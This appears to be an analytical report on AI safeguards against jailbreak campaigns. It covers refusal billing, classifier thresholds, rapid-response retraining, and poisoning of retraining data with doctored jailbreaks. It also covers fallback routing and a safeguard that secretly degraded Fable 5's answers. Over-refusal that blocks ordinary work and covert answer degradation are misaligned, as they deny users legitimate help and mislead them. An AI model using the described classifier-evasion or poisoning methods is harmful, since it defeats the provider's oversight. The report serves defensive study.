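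Anthropic's documentation gives no numbers for any of these measures. Finout, a company whose blog covers software costs, cited early data in which Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct refusals and the cyber category, so it doesn't measure how often Anthropic bills honest customers for mistaken refusals.

The biologist is in one of the billed categories. If she sends 100 short requests a day and the classifier refuses 20 of them, she pays 16 cents, which hardly matters. But the charge depends on the length of the request, and honest requests can be very long. If each of her requests included 200,000 tokens of research papers that the servers had not cached, each refusal would cost $1.60, so she would pay $32 a day for refusals. A 1,000-token jailbreak attempt costs 1/200 as much as one of those refusals. If she has set a weaker model to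 answer when the first refuses, she also pays for that answer.

Some honest customers break a rule without knowing it, so the provider might not count refusals of their requests as false positives. Anthropic notes that refusals for reasoning extraction usually come from prompts that ask the model to include its reasoning in the output, and gives a "reasoning" field in a data format as a common example. A developer might include such a field to check the model's work. The provider could then refuse and charge for every request with that field until the developer found the cause.

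The category for developing competing models raises a different objection. When it was new, the software developer Simon Willison argued that Anthropic should drop it. He was objecting to the refusals, which were then free, but the charge strengthens his objection. The category partly protects Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic accepts that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

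Customers may also have to pay for refusals triggered by text they didn't write. Anthropic says its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a customer who asks a harmless question about a web page could be billed for a refusal caused by something on the page.

A provider could reduce these costs by giving each account some free refusals every month. With 50 free refusals, an occasional user would never pay, while an attacker who sent 60,000 requests from one account would pay for nearly all of them. The biologist would use up her allowance in three days, so she would need a refund or a higher allowance once a reviewer had cleared her. The scheme has the usual weakness that an attacker would get another 50 free tries with every new account.

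### Whether the charge has worked

Anthropic's release notes, documentation and help article explain the purpose of the charge but report no effect on attacks. Figures on how many campaigns stopped, shrank or moved to another provider after 24 September would help show whether the charge worked. Without them, the case for billing refusals rests on the argument that a higher price discourages some attackers. The calculations above suggest that it has little effect on determined ones.

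Anthropic could test this with its own logs. Cyber refusals stayed free, so the company could compare how traffic changed in cyber and in the billed categories after billing began. If repetitive, high-refusal traffic fell sharply only in the billed categories, that would be fairly good evidence that billing had an effect.

The comparison would need care, because attackers might have moved to cyber when the other categories began to cost money. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days before the change, with stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5. The stricter classifiers alone could have increased biology refusals and hidden a fall in attacks. Counting accounts that behave like campaigns would be more informative than counting refusals, but it would depend on the same imperfect detectors the provider already uses to find campaigns.

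## Can safeguards be tightened while an attack is under way?

Rate limits and charges affect only the number and cost of an attacker's attempts, but a provider can also make each attempt less likely to work by changing its safety classifiers during the campaign. It can lower the score at which a classifier blocks a request, which takes effect at once but also blocks more legitimate requests. Or it can retrain the classifier on the attack, which takes longer but can be much more selective.

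### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1, and in an ordinary hour it receives 100 attacks and 100,000 honest requests. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens at three thresholds.

| Block scores of at least | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed (false negatives) | Honest requests blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
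| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 25 more attacks and blocks 90 more honest requests. Lowering it further to 0.5 stops only 10 more attacks and blocks another 900 honest requests, so the second step blocks 25 times as many honest requests as the first for each attack it stops.

A campaign changes this calculation. If attacks rose to 10,000 an hour with the same spread of scores, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would stop 1,000 more attacks and still block 900 more legitimate requests. A threshold that is too strict for an ordinary day might then be worth using, but only until the campaign ended.

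The provider can block fewer honest requests by lowering the threshold for suspect accounts only. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make detection more sensitive. The company may apply them to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. Suppose the suspect accounts send 80% of the attacks and 1% of the honest requests. In an ordinary hour, lowering their threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would stop 8 attacks and block 9 honest requests, if those honest requests score like everyone else's.

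Honest users under suspicion probably score higher, because they will include people like the biologist from the earlier sections. If every block counts as a violation, she may never go long enough without one for the filter to be removed, so the provider should count only blocks that a reviewer has confirmed as violations.

A blocking threshold is little use against a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look ordinary. To block a wording that scores 0.2, the provider would have to block everything that scores 0.2 or higher, which could be a large share of its legitimate traffic. Retraining the classifier can raise that wording's score while leaving most other scores roughly unchanged.

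### The safety margin

A provider can also create a safety margin before any attack begins by setting a threshold cautious enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories and described how the classifiers should treat each one.

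| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security), writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
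| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though the margin may catch some |

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier blocks scores of 0.4 and above, but only requests above 0.8 are seriously harmful. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score by 0.2 would let through requests that used to score between 0.4 and 0.6, which are probably harmless. A request for ransomware that used to score 0.9 would now score 0.7, and the classifier would still block it.

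Real jailbreaks lower some scores more than others. Anthropic says many are narrow, meaning they unlock only one specific behaviour, and that behaviour may lie inside the margin. A universal jailbreak can unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour however wide the margin is. So a report that someone has bypassed the safeguards doesn't by itself show that the model gave dangerous help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it ran tests that supported it in the best-known case.

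### The classifier trained after the June bypass

In that case, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone on 12 June. When Anthropic repeated the work with less capable models, several could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

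Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and announced it on 30 June. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the classifier was a poor tradeoff by the formula in the second section. An attacker could get the same help from a weaker model, so blocking the technique prevented almost no harm, while the false positives affected ordinary programming work. But the government lifted the export controls on the day Anthropic announced the classifier. If the classifier contributed to that decision, it also helped to restore the model for every customer.

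Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier, and a later model seems to block less. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Anthropic saw about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. That figure counts all blocks, not only the false positives mentioned in the headline. A classifier that missed more attacks would also produce fewer blocks, so the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from more accurate classification.

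### Loosening the biology safeguards

A broad block can take months to relax. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

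Anthropic got this result by rewriting the classifier's "constitution", a set of written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, rather than simply raising the threshold. The new rules described the harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

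The update mostly helped people whose questions were far from weapons research. Patients could now ask about lab results or symptoms, students could ask about biology for a class, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biologists who study pathogens would have noticed little difference. The company also said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

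The 85% is also a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks. Anthropic didn't publish the share of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers missed. A provider can cut false positives by 85% by accepting more false negatives, so without both miss rates an outsider can't tell how much the classifier itself improved.

### Retraining from a few examples

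A provider that retrains during a campaign may have only a few successful jailbreaks to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few are enough. They argued that providers should watch for new jailbreaks and quickly learn to block each kind, because no defence had proved fully robust.

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six known attack strategies. For each strategy, they gave a defence between one and a few dozen examples of successful attacks. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded, both with the same strategy and with a variant that was not in the examples. They also measured how often the system refused ordinary requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

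One example is far too little to train a classifier, so the researchers first had a language model write many imitations of it, aimed at different harmful goals, a step they call proliferation. In the most successful of their five methods, they generated about 1,000 imitations per attack strategy, mixed them with an equal number of harmless requests, and trained an existing safety classifier on the result. They then reset the classifier's threshold so that it would refuse as often as before. Otherwise, it might have stopped more attacks simply by blocking more requests of every kind.

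Given one example of each strategy, this method cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the unseen variants, averaged over three target models. It raised refusals of ordinary requests only slightly. Much of the gain came from training the classifier on imitations of the examples. When Peng and colleagues trained it on repeated copies of the original examples instead, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% with all the imitations.

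Another method had a language model write text patterns that match the known jailbreaks. Given one example, these patterns cut successful attacks using the same strategies more than fifteenfold. They did considerably worse on the variants, since an attacker can often escape a pattern by rewording the jailbreak.

The low refusal rate may not hold for other requests, because the harmless training examples and the test requests both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise WildChat. General chat also contains few requests from specialists, so a classifier could do well on this test and still block many more debugging requests, the kind on which Anthropic's June classifier made its additional mistakes.

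The variants were also fixed in advance, so the test didn't include attackers who studied the new classifier and responded to it. The target models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and these percentages don't show whether proliferation and retraining would work equally well with newer ones.

Even a perfect version of the method would allow some harm, because the provider learns from attacks that have already succeeded. Peng and colleagues note that the method suits low-stakes failures, where the provider has time to fix a weakness before much harm accumulates. It could work well against a fraud campaign that needs thousands of answers, but it offers much less protection when a single answer could help someone make a weapon. For requests of that kind, a provider needs a wide safety margin from the start.

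The provider also has to notice successful jailbreaks. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one way to do this. Claude assesses each conversation just after answering and flags suspicious ones for later review. On Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. If that means 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, the base-rate problem applies here too, and most flags will be wrong when attacks are rare. A provider that trained its classifier on these flags without checking them would then mostly teach it to block honest users.

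### Keeping up with new attacks

Retraining has to continue after the first campaign, because attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

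Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own decisions, treating whatever it had flagged as a jailbreak and everything else as harmless. This version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as many as a version retrained on human labels. However, the detector needs enough human labels to start with, and one week of them was too little to reach that false-positive rate.

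Training a detector on its own decisions worked because the jailbreaks in this collection changed slowly. People had written them by hand, mostly without knowing about the detector. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack not in the collection, the weekly detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other. An automated campaign could well produce attacks like these, and a detector that misses them will label them harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

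A second system did better on the new attacks, catching 51% and 79%. It looks for requests that produced a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, and tests whether the jailbreak also works with ten other questions. This lets it recognise jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. But it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for human analysts, who could add them to the training data.

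Companies that sell guardrails combine quick, crude updates with slower, better ones. Swanda and colleagues report that Cisco releases text patterns first, as interim protection, while it retrains its detection models. Cisco takes several days to weeks to release a new model, because the model can change decisions in unexpected places and break a customer's software. A pattern affects only the requests that match it, so its effects are easier to predict. This order makes sense given Peng and colleagues' results, since patterns stop exact repeats quickly and retraining works better against variants. But Swanda and colleagues were describing their own employer's product, and they didn't measure how much faster or more accurate this approach made the defence.

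### Contaminated training data

The main objection to retraining during an attack is that the attacker supplies the training examples. Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that an attacker who submits doctored jailbreaks can make the retrained classifier block legitimate requests on a chosen subject. They tested a version of the Rapid Response method, which they say Anthropic has adopted in its production safeguards.

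Proliferation multiplies the attacker's influence because it turns each collected jailbreak into several training examples. In one experiment, the average was about 3.3, so 18 doctored submissions could supply 60 of the 6,000 examples, or 1%. With that much contamination, the classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Other versions of the attack made it block every multiple-choice question, or nearly every request that mentioned ChatGPT. A classifier trained on clean data blocked almost none of the multiple-choice questions.

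Contamination can also help attackers directly. In a second set of experiments, Huang and colleagues made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen. In such an attack, retraining the classifier to stop a campaign would give the attacker a new way to get past it.

In one of the two defences Huang and colleagues tested, a language model screened submissions before proliferation. It missed 10.3% of the doctored ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the rest. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 doctored submissions to get 18 through, which is a small number for an automated campaign. The provider could make this harder by limiting how many training examples come from any one group of linked accounts, though an attacker with well-separated accounts would avoid the limit.

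For the other defence, Huang and colleagues replaced the model that writes the imitations with one trained to resist malicious instructions. The rate of blocked law questions fell from 98% to 0%. They caution that they used fixed attacks, and that an attacker who adapted to the new model might do better. They also argue that a rapid-response system can't combine fast adaptation, good performance for honest users and resistance to manipulated data. That claim looks too strong, because their own result shows that at least one known attack can be countered.

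Diluting the doctored examples with more harmless ones could require so much data that it slows retraining and defeats its purpose. Half of the training set already consisted of harmless requests, and the attack still worked. Huang and colleagues estimate that undoctored data would have to outweigh the rest by orders of magnitude.

### Checking an update before it blocks anyone

The provider can check the new classifier for damage before release instead of trying to keep every bad example out of the training data. It can run the old and new classifiers on honest requests held out of training and compare which ones each blocks. These requests should come from before the campaign or from verified customers, because otherwise the attacker could contaminate the test too.

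An average over all honest traffic can hide harm to users in one subject, as with the biologist's false positives. When Huang and colleagues contaminated the classifier to block particular subjects, it also blocked an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects, which a provider used to a rate of 0.1% would notice immediately. But a version aimed at coding blocked every request in a standard coding test and none of the general chat requests. A provider that tested only on general chat would have released it, so each important subject needs its own sample of honest requests.

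A small sample can reveal a severe failure but not a moderate increase in errors. If a classifier blocks 98% of legal questions, testing it on five will probably expose the problem. To be 95% confident that it blocks fewer than 1%, the provider would need to see it allow about 300 honest legal questions in a row. Testing on honest requests also can't reveal the second kind of contamination, where the classifier misses attacks. Testing on stored attacks can reveal it only if they happen to contain the attacker's chosen feature.

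A staged release catches some of what these tests miss. Swanda and colleagues at Cisco first run a new version in "shadow mode", where it scores live requests but doesn't block them. They compare its decisions with the current version's, then move customers over gradually. They keep old versions running so they can switch back at once if something goes wrong.

The campaign continues during these checks, but a lower threshold for suspect accounts, or a text pattern tested on stored requests, can provide some protection in the meantime. These measures also harm honest users, so each should expire automatically on a date set when the provider introduces it. Staff then have to justify keeping a rule that could otherwise remain long after everyone has forgotten the attack. An attacker who learns the date could wait for it, so the provider should keep it private and check for renewed attacks before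 the rule expires.

Expiry is less effective for a retrained classifier. The provider can switch back to the previous version, but if the doctored examples stay in the training data, they will affect every later version. The provider therefore needs to record which campaign each example came from, so that it can delete those examples and retrain.

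## What should a blocked request receive instead of an answer?

When a classifier blocks a request, the provider still has to send a reply. An honest user needs one that lets them continue their work, but an attacker's program will use the same reply to choose its next attempt.

### Four kinds of reply

The simplest reply is a refusal. The provider can also answer only the harmless part of the question, or pass the request to a weaker model. Or it can have the original model give a worse, or even false, answer without telling the user.

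| Reply | What an honest user loses | What an automated attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | The whole answer | This attempt failed |
| Partial safe answer | The details the provider considers dangerous | Roughly where the limit lies |
| Fallback to a named model | Some quality | This attempt failed |
| Answer silently made worse | Some quality, and the chance to notice the loss | Very little, until someone checks the answer |

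An automated attacker can use a clear refusal to decide when to try a different approach. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task. Whenever the safeguards blocked it, the attacker restarted or went back to an earlier point in the conversation. Without a visible block, it would have had to work out from the answers when to go back.

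Partial answers are most useful when a question mixes safe and unsafe parts. If someone asks how a toxin affects the body and how to make it, the model can describe the symptoms and treatment but decline to explain how to make it. A classifier that only scores the request can't do this, so partial answers usually depend on the main model's training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. Improving on both matters because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse at the other.

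However, partial answers give an attacker finer feedback than plain refusals, which all look alike. An answer with slightly more detail than the last one shows the attacker that the search is going in the right direction. An attacker could also collect harmless-looking pieces from many sessions and combine them, which Isak and Dressman designed Magnet to detect.

If an attacker could have asked the weaker model directly, falling back to that model is no riskier than refusing, even though the attacker gets an answer. Both responses withhold the extra help that the stronger model would have given, but fallback is much less of a loss to honest users. The invented figures in the second section gave fallback a benefit of 40 and a loss to an honest user of 5, so a provider needed to be 11.1% sure of an attack. If a refusal had the same benefit but a loss of 15, the provider would need to be 27%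 sure.

This argument assumes that the weaker model is safe enough to handle the request. In Franco's tests, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded more often against Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback model, than against Fable 5. A jailbreak that failed on the stronger model might therefore work on the weaker one, though the answer would probably be less useful. The fallback model needs its own safeguards, which Anthropic's Opus models have.

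### How Anthropic's fallback works

Anthropic's documentation describes a sequence that can run within a single API call:

1. A safety classifier fires, and the requested model stops or never starts its answer.
2. The API records a refusal and usually gives it a category, which is cyber, biology, frontier model development, reasoning extraction or general harms.
3. If Anthropic recommends a fallback model for that category, the API runs the same request on it. Otherwise the refusal stands.
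4. The response names the model that answered, marks the point where it took over, and gives the category of the refusal.

Developers can instead list up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. They can choose only from the permitted fallbacks that Anthropic publishes for each model. If all the chosen models refuse, the developer receives the last refusal.

A classifier can also fire after the answer has begun. If the API is streaming the answer, the weaker model continues from the text already sent. Otherwise, the API discards the partial text and the weaker model starts again. The weaker model usually can't read the stronger model's earlier reasoning, so it may have to work out again how to approach a long task.

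According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's apps automatically switch models when a request is blocked, show a notice, and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If a user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

The choice of weaker model depends on the subject. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with its help articles for Fable 5 and 5.1 and for Opus 5 and 5.5, as they stood in autumn 2026.

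| Subject of the blocked request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber techniques | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | Not restricted in this way |
| Reasoning extraction | No recommended fallback | No fallback | No fallback |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the difference in biology. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to serious risk, so it can take over Fable 5's biology questions and doesn't need to pass its own to a weaker model. Anthropic considers Opus 5 capable enough in cyber to need a fallback itself, so blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8. The company seems to choose the strongest model that lacks the dangerous skill as the fallback,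 which gives honest users the best answer it considers safe.

### Why some requests have no fallback

Reasoning extraction is an exception to this scheme. When Fable 5 launched, requests that the classifiers flagged as distillation went to Opus 4.8. The later API documentation recommends no fallback for reasoning extraction and tells developers to change the prompt instead. The help article for Fable 5 still lists distillation among the requests that may fall back, so the apps may treat it differently than the API does.

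Anthropic says only that it matches the safeguards for each model and category to the model's capability. But sending the request to a weaker model doesn't solve the problem if the provider wants to protect the reasoning of all its models. Opus 4.8 may be much less help than Fable 5 to someone planning a cyberattack, but its written-out reasoning could still be good training material for a rival. An honest developer can also usually fix a request that asks for the model's reasoning by removing that instruction, which is better than getting an answer from the wrong model.

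### Why API customers have to opt in

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that the API blocks a flagged request by default and returns the reason, without trying another model. The company doesn't explain this choice, but there are good reasons for it. A developer may have tested a product with only one model, and another model's answer could be in the wrong format or too weak for the task. Anthropic mentions this concern when explaining why developers might name their own fallback models. The developer also has to pay for the second answer, and the request may use a feature the fallback model doesn't support.

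Software that checks only for errors will miss refusals, because the API returns them as successful responses. The fallback setting also doesn't carry over to further model calls that an agent makes while using its tools. Anthropic therefore recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and triggering an alert when the two counts diverge.

### Why one block affects later answers

For about an hour after a fallback, the API normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over, provided those requests also have fallback enabled. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. To identify the conversation, the API stores a hash (a short code computed from the text so far) rather than the text itself.

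Anthropic introduced sticky routing to avoid paying for attempts that the classifiers would predictably block again. The blocked question usually stays in the conversation, so it could trigger the same classifier on every later turn. In the apps, the model menu stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Anthropic warns that the classifier may then fire again for the same reason, though editing the earlier message often helps.

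This makes a false positive more harmful than it first appears. Suppose the biologist from the earlier sections asks about a virus, then asks 30 questions about the layout of a grant application. If the virus question triggers the fallback, the weaker model may write all 30 later answers too. In the API, the later answers don't carry the marker that shows a change of model, because no model refused on those turns. Each response still names the model that wrote it, but a developer who looks only for the marker would count one affected answer instead of 31.

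Sticky routing applies to the conversation rather than the account, so honest users and attackers alike can get the stronger model back by starting a new conversation. It therefore saves money but does little to stop a campaign.

### How many people get the weaker model

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that are blocked could be much lower. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering the safeguards, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of requests triggered them.

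But the chance varies between users. If a classifier flags 20% of the biologist's requests, nearly 99% of her 20-request sessions will include a fallback. The real rate for biologists at launch was probably higher than 20%, because Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back for most biology and chemistry questions. The average looked low because most customers asked about other subjects.

Independent testers had the same problem, because difficult science questions are much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. The model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

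Testers had to decide how to score refusals. Vals AI, which also runs independent benchmarks, published two sets of scores, one that used Opus 4.8's answers when Fable 5 refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked 2nd with the fallback answers, at 93.18%, and 94th without them, at 55.56%. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. On Vals AI's overall index, though, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

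Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the tasks that Opus 4.8 had partly or wholly handled included, the pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. Such a comparison has to use the same tasks for every model, as this one did, because Fable 5 could otherwise gain an advantage by refusing the hardest ones.

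Testers had to search the logs to find those tasks, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. An on-screen notice is enough for a person in a chat, but software needs the same information somewhere the program will read it.

Someone who wants to know what the underlying model can do should exclude the fallback answers from the score, while a customer choosing a service should include them. The *System Card* shows why including them also matters for safety. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the safeguards had passed the work to Opus 4.8.

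### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

OpenAI began rerouting suspect requests four months before Fable 5's launch. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex, and classed it as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers checked for suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was weaker at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

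The notices weren't ready everywhere when the rerouting began. An early edition of OpenAI's page said that only the latest test version of the command-line tool told users about a switch, and that the others would follow within days. On 12 February, a paying customer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a forum thread, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The model's name had been in the technical record, but few people would have looked there.

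Some of the rerouted users were doing ordinary programming. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained of false cybersecurity triggers that locked people out of the model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, found dozens of reported false positives in Codex's public issue tracker. A bug apparently caused some of the mistaken flags, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it. These reports show that mistakes happened but not how often, since satisfied users had no reason to post and others may never have noticed the switch.

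OpenAI's system could also affect much more of a customer's work than Anthropic's does. Vaughan explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from the account, whatever its subject. The user then had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme or wait for the restriction to end. OpenAI acknowledged that verification wouldn't suit everyone and said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

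By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was letting some users choose what to do when a request needed extra safety checks. According to an OpenAI help page, these users see a message that the checks may take time, and they can wait or retry with a faster model that may be less capable. Whether the message appears depends on the request and on recent activity in the account. An honest user can choose between losing some time and losing some quality, and doesn't need to check a log to learn that the model has changed.

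For the API, by contrast, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to an error and a temporary loss of access to the model, and doesn't mention an automatic fallback. For GPT-6 Astra, the safeguards also cover the model's unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that mistakes could interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

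Stopping a task can be safer than letting a weaker model finish it. If an agent has changed half the files in a project, a weaker model might misunderstand the plan and damage the rest. But stopping can leave the project half finished, so the better choice depends on whether the developer can easily restore the earlier version.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The rerouted Codex users could at least find the model's name in their logs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included one safeguard that it meant to hide from users. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, such as with the systems that train a model across many computers, Fable 5 would still answer under its own name, but Anthropic would make it less effective.

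Anthropic disclosed this in the original system card, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). It wrote that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model and that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". According to an excerpt in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included changing the user's prompt and using steering vectors. Steering vectors adjust a model's internal computations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

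The hidden restriction was meant to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 requests, most of them from people working on language models. Some coverage, including WinBuzzer's, called the restriction a defence against distillation, but Anthropic's original text listed distillation separately, among the subjects with a visible fallback.

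Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Dean W. Ball, a critic quoted by WinBuzzer, warned that the policy "could silently damage all sorts of work", including his own. A researcher who gets bad code from a model will usually assume that the idea was wrong or the model made a mistake. They might spend days looking for the error, or abandon a good idea because its test failed, whereas a plain refusal would have denied them only the answer.

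A hidden safeguard also undermines evaluations. Vals AI could publish scores with and without fallback answers because it knew which answers came from Opus 4.8. If a safeguard had instead made Fable 5 answer some questions badly without disclosing it, nobody outside Anthropic could have distinguished those answers from ordinary failures.

Other objections concerned the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune that a lab worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He objected that Anthropic had restricted its competitors but not itself, which would be true however openly it did so.

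### Anthropic's apology and its warning

Within 48 hours, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The company apologised and called its original decision "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

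Anthropic also explained in the statement why it had chosen an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly and, it said, with very few false positives.

The argument for hidden safeguards has some merit. With a visible notice, an attacker learns after every attempt whether the classifier fired, and a program can use thousands of these results to find wordings that pass. To compensate, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including more from honest users. A hidden safeguard avoids some of this extra blocking because the attacker doesn't know which attempts to change.

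Secretly giving attackers worse answers protects the provider only while they can't tell those answers from ordinary ones. A company developing a competing model can test the code it receives, and may have more time and money to do so than an honest graduate student. The people the safeguard is meant to hinder may therefore be the most likely to notice the degraded answers.

Secrecy also makes false positives harder to find. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards, but users can't report a block they don't know about. Anthropic may have been right that its hidden safeguard made few mistakes, but it would have had to find almost all of them itself, and users could not have checked the claim.

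A provider can keep some information from attackers without deceiving anyone. It can say that a safeguard blocked the request and give the general category, but withhold the score, the threshold and the exact wording that triggered the safeguard. The category helps an attacker a little, but an honest developer often needs it to correct a harmless prompt.

### Deliberately misleading replies

A provider could go further and waste an attacker's effort by answering suspected jailbreaks with decoys, which look like successful results but contain nothing useful. Automated campaigns are vulnerable to this because they produce too many answers for people to read, so the attacker usually relies on a second program to judge which attempts worked. A decoy that fools this program can end the search early or send it in the wrong direction.

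In an invented example, an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 get a harmful answer. The provider detects 9,000 of the others and answers them with decoys, and a tenth of the decoys fool the attacker's judging program. The attacker then has 910 apparent successes, only 1.1% of them real. At five minutes each, a person would need about 76 hours to check them all. Real successes are so rare that false ones far outnumber them, which is the same base-rate problem that makes most of a provider's flags wrong.

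Decoy answers lose their benefit if the attacker can check them quickly. A program can often test whether code works, so decoys would probably be weakest against cyber campaigns. They would work better in biology, where it might take weeks in a laboratory to discover that an answer is false. The provider would also have to produce thousands of convincing decoys that contain nothing both true and dangerous, without a person reading each one.

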